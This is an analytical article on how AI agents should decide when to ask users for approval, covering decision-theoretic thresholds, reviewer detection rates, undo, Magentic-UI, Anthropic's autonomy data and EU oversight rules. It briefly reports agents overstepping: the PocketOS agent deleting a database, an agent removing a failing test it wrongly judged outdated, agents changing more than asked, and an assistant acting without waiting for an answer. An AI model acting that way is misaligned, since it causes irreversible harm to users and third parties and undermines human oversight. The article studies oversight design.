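On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans. The company notes that its published safety data cover only Claude Code. People use the other apps for different work, and many have less technical knowledge, so the human and automated detection rates may not apply to those apps.

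Anthropic says in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and advises reviewing high-stakes production changes by hand. Some of the customers Vorwerck interviewed set limits on other kinds of work. Kai Zhou at Nuro reads each of Claude's comments on a colleague's code before it goes out. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at the healthcare company Garner Health, has set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. These precautions depend on recognising sensitive work in advance, but a developer who asks an agent to tidy up a project may have no reason to think the task is sensitive.

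## Deciding when to ask the user, and for what

Users who reserve manual approval for sensitive work must decide in advance which actions the system should ask them about. Designers make the same decision for everyone who uses their system. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes a way to make this decision for interfaces in which either the user or the software can start an action.

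His example was LookOut, a program that worked inside Microsoft Outlook. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to see their calendar or schedule a meeting. It had learned to do this from about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling. It could then fill in an appointment for the user to edit and save, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing.

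### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Horvitz gives each possible outcome a *utility*, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user. If *g* is the probability that the user has the goal in question, such as scheduling a meeting, then

expected utility of acting = g × utility of a wanted action + (1 − g) × utility of an unwanted action

The same formula applies to asking and to doing nothing, and the program chooses whichever option scores highest. These illustrative utilities show how that works:

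| | User wants an appointment | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Fill it in | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ask first | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Asking is slightly worse than acting when the user wants the appointment, because it adds a step, but much better when the user doesn't. With these numbers, the program should do nothing if *g* is below 29%, ask if it is between 29% and 86%, and act if it is higher. If the user is concentrating on something else, so that an unnecessary question scores only 0.6, asking is best only between 44% and 80%. Horvitz wanted the thresholds to change with the situation, and LookOut also let users set the utilities or the two thresholds themselves.

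Several of Horvitz's 12 principles aim to limit the harm from a wrong guess. If LookOut couldn't determine the date of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week instead of creating an appointment on a guessed date. If the user ignored a question, the program withdrew it after a while. Horvitz also found that people took longer to be ready to schedule anything when a message was long, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with long messages.

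The calculation assumes that the user answers correctly, which is reasonable for a question like "Do you want to schedule this?" It is less reasonable for a permission prompt, because the user may approve a harmful command without reading or understanding it. A rule for when agents should ask therefore needs to include how often users catch harmful commands.

### When a prompt is worth the time

Let *p* be the probability that an action will cause harm, *L* the loss if it does, *d* the detection rate, and *c* the cost of asking, with *L* and *c* both in seconds of the user's time. If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is *pL*. If it asks, the user spends *c*, and the harmful actions that the user misses still go ahead:

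expected cost with a prompt = c + (1 − d) × p × L

This is lower than *pL* when

d × p × L > c

A prompt is worthwhile if the harm it is expected to prevent outweighs the time it takes. The table shows how large the expected loss (*pL*) must be to justify a ten-second prompt.

| Detection rate | Smallest expected loss worth a prompt |
|---|---|
| 100% (a perfect reviewer) | 10 seconds |
| 60% (about the rate in Yan's study) | 17 seconds |
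| 13.6% (Anthropic's testers overall) | 74 seconds |
| 5% (the same testers after 50 or more prompts) | 200 seconds |

Suppose the notes in the "scratch" folder would take ten hours to rewrite. At a detection rate of 13.6%, the agent should ask before deleting the folder if the chance that the developer needs the notes is more than about 1 in 490. At a detection rate of 5%, that chance must exceed 1 in 180.

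Each extra prompt can also make later ones less useful. In a hypothetical session, the agent ends by asking about ten risky actions, each with an expected loss of 300 seconds. If the developer catches 17% of harmful actions, each prompt saves 51 seconds and takes ten to answer, so the ten prompts save a net 410 seconds. If the agent has already asked about 50 routine actions, and the detection rate has fallen to 5% as a result, the same ten prompts save a net 50 seconds. The routine prompts therefore take 500 seconds to answer and reduce the later savings by 360 seconds. This assumes that fatigue caused the whole decline among Anthropic's testers, which their study did not establish.

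A prompt also prevents less harm if an automated reviewer checks the same action. In Anthropic's study, people refused only six of the 1,053 dangerous commands that auto mode would have allowed. At that rate, adding a ten-second prompt to auto mode is worthwhile only if the expected loss without any review is at least 29 minutes. A change to a production database could easily meet that threshold, but most file edits would not.

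The ten seconds cover only the time the user spends on the prompt. If the agent can't do anything else while it waits and the user has gone to lunch for an hour, *c* also includes any loss from the hour's delay.

### How undo changes the answer

If an attempt to undo the action succeeds with probability *u* and costs *k*, then *L* in the rule becomes

expected loss after harm = u × k + (1 − u) × L

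Suppose the developer has a backup that restores "scratch" in five minutes and works 95% of the time. The expected loss falls from ten hours to about 35 minutes, so the agent should ask only if the chance of harm exceeds 3.5%, up from 0.2%.

Of those 35 minutes, 30 come from the one case in 20 where the backup fails. Restoring it twice as fast would save little more than two minutes, whereas raising its reliability from 95% to 99% would bring the expected loss down to 11 minutes. Testing backups is therefore a better way to reduce the need for prompts than speeding up recovery. (The formula leaves out the time spent on failed recovery attempts, which makes an unreliable undo look slightly better than it is.)

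Developers seem willing to accept this exchange. *From Delegation to Action Approval* asked 203 people who use coding agents what would make them give agents more autonomy. In more than half of the answers, respondents wanted agents that have limits, show what they are doing, or can undo it.

### What the rule leaves out

Nobody knows *p*, the probability of harm, for a particular action. A company can estimate an average by counting how often users regret a type of command, but if harm occurs once in 500 uses, it needs thousands of uses for a reliable figure. The average also doesn't show which uses are harmful. Deleting a temporary folder is almost always harmless, but occasionally the folder contains a developer's notes. The agent could estimate the risk for each case, but its estimate is likely to be too low when it has misunderstood the request.

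The rule also treats all losses as the user's. When the PocketOS agent deleted a database, the rental firms and their customers bore much of the loss. A developer who counts only their own time will want too few prompts, because they spend all the time needed to answer them but bear only part of the harm from an error. In a conversation, however, the listener shares the delay, so both people wait if T15 spends ten seconds checking a sentence.

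Finally, people may want to make a decision themselves even when the system would have made the same one. Users of AAC wanted phrases to sound like them, which has little to do with preventing harm. A designer could add the value of authorship, *a*, to the rule, so that the system asks when *dpL* + *a* > *c*. This value would be close to zero for a request about the air conditioning and high for a letter of condolence. When *a* is high, the system should offer a draft to edit or a choice of wordings, because a yes-or-no prompt gives the user no way to change the words.

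Even with rough numbers, the rule helps in choosing among the ways a system can involve its user.

### Asking about serious actions

One approach is to ask only before actions that could do lasting harm. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Its developers labelled each type of action as always, sometimes or never irreversible. Magentic-UI asks for approval before every upload, because uploads are always irreversible, and never asks before scrolling. Clicking a button could do almost anything, so a language model judges whether each click needs approval.

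Asking only before serious actions saves a lot of time if those actions are rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude classified almost a million actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, and that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, if an agent takes 1,000 actions and each prompt takes ten seconds, prompting before the irreversible ones would take 80 seconds, while prompting before all of them would take nearly three hours. The 0.8% is approximate, because Claude judged each action without seeing the whole session, and Anthropic could not tell which actions were only tests.

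People broadly agree on when they want to be asked. In the developer survey, 65% of respondents wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. When Mozannar and colleagues had 12 people try Magentic-UI, participants wanted to approve payments and outgoing email, but six saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart.

The labels can be wrong, though, and a reversible action can still leak a secret. Users may also approve a serious request without reviewing it carefully. In the survey, 21% of developers said they often let an agent read secrets or other sensitive files without looking closely at the request, and 36% said the same about requests to access the internet and outside services. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were only slightly less likely to do this kind of thing: 61% of them often approved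 at least one of seven types of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. Developers who inspected line-by-line changes to the code were more careful about destructive commands, perhaps because they were used to having something concrete to check.

### Asking when the model is unsure

LookOut asked the user when its estimate fell between two thresholds. Agents built on language models usually rely on written instructions instead. Magentic-UI's lead model can assign steps to the user as it does to the other agents on its team. It may ask the user to clarify the task, but should ask for help only after the other agents have tried and failed. Mozannar and colleagues worded these instructions by trying the system informally, because they had no data on when an interruption would have been right.

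Magentic-UI's developers tested it on 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks with known answers. Magentic-UI alone completed 30.3% of them. It completed 51.9% when it could ask a simulated user for help, although it did so in only 10% of tasks. The simulated user was another language model that had a human-written plan for each task.

Even if every one of those requests had turned a failure into a success, they would account for only ten of the almost 22 percentage points gained. The simulated user also commented on the agent's plans, and supplied the final answer in the 18% of tasks where the agent had none. The experiment shows that a little well-informed help can be valuable, but not that the agent knew when to ask for it. The agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models would need less help with such questions.

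Anthropic's usage study suggests that models have some sense of their own uncertainty. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request, and 11% were to get approval for an action. Anthropic cautions that Claude may still ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments.

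Each time the agent asks a question, the user needs time to get back into the task and time to answer. Two participants in the Magentic-UI study wanted the agent to ask several questions in one interruption. If it takes 20 seconds to catch up and ten to answer each question, five questions take 150 seconds when asked separately and 70 when asked together. But the agent can only combine questions it already has, and many arise from what it finds as it works.

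This pattern fails when the model is confidently wrong. An agent that wrongly assigns high confidence to a failing test being out of date would remove it without asking. *Hedwig* (2026) presents a prototype coding agent that learns from such mistakes. It records the plans a developer edits and the commands they approve or reject, and uses this record to decide when to ask. It has not yet been tested in user studies. One risk is that reflexive approvals will train it to ask less. LookOut had better data because it learned from whether people opened their calendars soon after reading a message, which they did only if they wanted to.

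### Approving a plan, or writing one together

Approving a plan replaces many short reviews with one longer review. If a developer spends two minutes reviewing a plan that leads to 60 commands, the review takes a fifth of the time that 60 ten-second prompts would. Users also reject plans much more often than single actions.

But a plan describes actions in general terms, and the harm may come from a detail it omits, as when "remove temporary files" becomes a command to delete "scratch". Magentic-UI's plans had a median of two steps on three of the four benchmarks Mozannar and colleagues used, which leaves most decisions to the agent. Magentic-UI also made a new plan in 52.9% of tasks on WebGames, a set of browser puzzles. It asks the user to approve the new plan, because otherwise it would be relying on the user's consent to the old one.

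Magentic-UI also lets the user help write the plan. If the request is unclear, it first asks a question. It then lists the steps in plain language, and the user can edit them, comment on them or ask for a new list before accepting. This helps even when the request is clear, because the user may know something about how to carry it out. Someone who wants a laptop charger might see that the agent intends to search Amazon and tell it that only the manufacturer sells the right one. That correction takes a few seconds and saves the user from having to return the wrong charger and order another.

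The 12 participants had an hour with the system and ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting recipes, and comparing ticket prices for an aquarium. Seven often edited the plan before it started, usually to add personal preferences. One found editing easier than writing a plan from scratch. Ten also changed something while the agent was working, which suggests that people can't settle everything at the start. These changes had mixed success, and three participants were disappointed that the agent had not followed theirs. Participants also complained about having to approve changes they had asked for.

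Participants gave the system a respectable usability score of about 75 out of 100, but only five wanted to use it often, and most complained that it was slow. The study shows that people value shaping a plan, but because it had no comparison group, it does not show that doing so prevents errors or saves time overall.

### Watching and interrupting

A user can also let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. Anthropic's usage study is the largest source of evidence on this. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but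 by monitoring its actions rather than approving each one.

That interpretation is plausible, but there are others. People who reach 750 sessions may always have differed from those who stopped using the product. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. Their turns may also be longer. If they were twice as long as newcomers' turns, interrupting 9% of them would mean slightly fewer interruptions per minute than the newcomers' 5%. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, when users still had to approve actions by default, so part of the change came from people turning the approval prompts off.

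Interruptions also seem better suited to correcting the direction of the work than to stopping a dangerous command. In the developer survey, 57% said they watch the agent's output and intervene when necessary. The most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% had intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. Such commands may be rarer, but they leave less time to react. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, while a misunderstanding can unfold over many minutes.

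The agent loses no time under this arrangement, but the user has to keep watching. Half of the developers surveyed said both that agents reduced their workload and that at least five of ten supervision activities were very or extremely demanding. Users can save effort by looking away, but they then lose this protection. One Magentic-UI participant objected that watching the agent the whole time "defeats the whole purpose" of having one.

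### Letting the user choose the mode

The stakes of speech can change from one minute to the next. During small talk, a wrong word matters less than a long pause, but a patient consenting to an operation should check every word before it is spoken. A speech BCI could offer a fast mode that voices each sentence immediately and a confirmed mode that waits for the user's approval.

If T15 used fast mode for nine out of ten sentences and spent ten seconds checking each of the others, his effective rate would be about 52 words per minute, ignoring the system's own delays. If he instead spent three seconds reviewing every sentence, his rate would be 44. Having two modes could therefore give him a higher average speed and more than three times as long to check important sentences.

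The developer survey offers some support for leaving the setting to the user. Respondents rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Overall differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, and differences between activities only 2.1%. Giving everyone the same setting for an activity would therefore suit few people. The other 70.3% may partly reflect developers differing in which activities they trust an agent with, in which case each person would need more than one setting.

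For speech, the closest evidence is that T15 turns off the rating step in emergencies. This shows that one experienced user finds such a choice useful, but it doesn't show how reliably people would switch modes during a conversation.

The obvious danger is having the wrong mode on. A patient might be chatting in fast mode when a doctor comes in and asks for consent to a procedure. The answer is likely to be short, and T15's decoder does worse on short utterances. Fast mode could switch itself off after a few minutes, and the system could let the user hold back a single sentence without opening a menu. A doctor who knows about the modes can also ask the patient to confirm the answer.

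People who choose a faster mode don't necessarily take more care elsewhere. Developers in the survey who gave agents more autonomy were no more likely to use other safeguards. They also tended to approve more actions without close review when the agent asked for permission.

### The patterns compared

A system can combine these patterns. Claude Code, for instance, can ask the user to approve a plan, have a model review the commands, and let the user interrupt at any point. Most of the evidence in the table is about what people do or prefer, and none of it measures how many harmful actions a pattern stops.

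| Pattern | Time cost | Best evidence | Main way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about serious actions | A pause before a few actions | Only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible to Anthropic's classifier | The system misjudges an action, or the user approves without reading |
| Ask when the model is unsure | An answer, plus time to catch up | With a well-informed simulated user, Magentic-UI completed 51.9% of tasks instead of 30.3% | The model is confidently wrong |
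| Approve a plan | One longer review | Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of single actions | The harm is in a detail the plan leaves out |
| Write the plan together | Editing at the start, and often later | Seven of Magentic-UI's 12 participants often edited plans beforehand | The agent doesn't follow the edits, or new choices arise later |
| Watch and interrupt | The user's continuing attention | Interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of turns with experience | The harm is done before the user notices |
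| Choose a mode | Switching between modes | T15 turns off the rating step when he needs to speak quickly | The user forgets which mode is on |

### An email assistant with three actions

Suppose an assistant can draft replies, archive messages and send email. The invented figures below show how the rule separates these three actions. The expected loss accounts for undo, which for sending means a short delay during which the user can take the message back.

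| Action | Chance of a mistake | Loss if the user can't undo it | Chance that undo works | Time to undo | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply | 30% | 20 seconds | None needed | None | 6 seconds |
| Archive a message | 5% | 1 hour | 95% | 20 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Send a message | 2% | 2 hours | 30% | 10 seconds | 101 seconds |

Drafting goes wrong most often but needs no prompt, because the user loses only the time it takes to fix or discard a bad draft. Archiving a single message doesn't justify a ten-second prompt either, since the user can nearly always get the message back. Sending a message does justify one, whether the user catches 60% of mistakes (a threshold of 17 seconds) or only 13.6% (74 seconds). If the assistant also asked about every draft and every archived message, and the user caught only 5% of mistakes, the threshold would rise to 200 seconds and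 even the prompt before sending would no longer be worth the time.

The answer for archiving changes if the assistant applies one rule to many messages. An expected loss of ten seconds per message adds up to more than an hour over 400 messages, so the assistant should ask once, about the rule: "Archive everything older than 15 February that isn't on your list?" The user can judge that in a few seconds without reading 400 subject lines. The software has to make the assistant wait for an answer, which Summer Yue's did not.

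Permanently deleting a message raises the expected loss from ten seconds to 180, because the message can't be recovered. That is enough to justify a prompt at either detection rate. Moving unwanted messages to a trash folder for a month would be better, because it makes most of those prompts unnecessary.

Outgoing messages also vary in how much harm a mistake would do. If a mistake in confirming a meeting with a colleague would take two minutes to sort out, a 2% chance of error means an expected loss of about two seconds, and the assistant can send the message by itself. A mistake in a message to a client could cause a far greater loss, much of which may fall on the client. When the assistant can't tell which kind of message it is handling, it can follow Horvitz's advice to do less and do it correctly, by leaving a finished draft for the user to send. The user then reads and sends the message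 in one step, and can still change the wording.

### What EU law requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, and disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to intervene or to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

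Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt from this requirement. Article 14's general approach is close to Anthropic's recommendation in its usage study that rules should focus on whether people can monitor and intervene effectively. Anthropic sells agents that run with few prompts, so it benefits from such rules, but the low detection rates for routine approval support the same conclusion.

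These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is now in force (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. A speech BCI sold as a medical device would probably belong to the second group. A coding agent used for ordinary software work would probably fall outside the high-risk rules, even though it can delete a company's database.

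The article sets no minimum time for a person to react, so a working stop button could meet the requirement and still be useless against a deletion that takes nine seconds. Stopping "in a safe state" is also harder than just stopping, because the interruption may itself cause harm, for example if a speech BCI falls silent after "I want the operation" or an agent halts halfway through moving a database. Providers will have to decide in advance where each system can safely stop.

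Article 14 also requires that the people overseeing a system be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness may not be enough to prevent it. In the developer survey, 70% of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they needed to do because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions.
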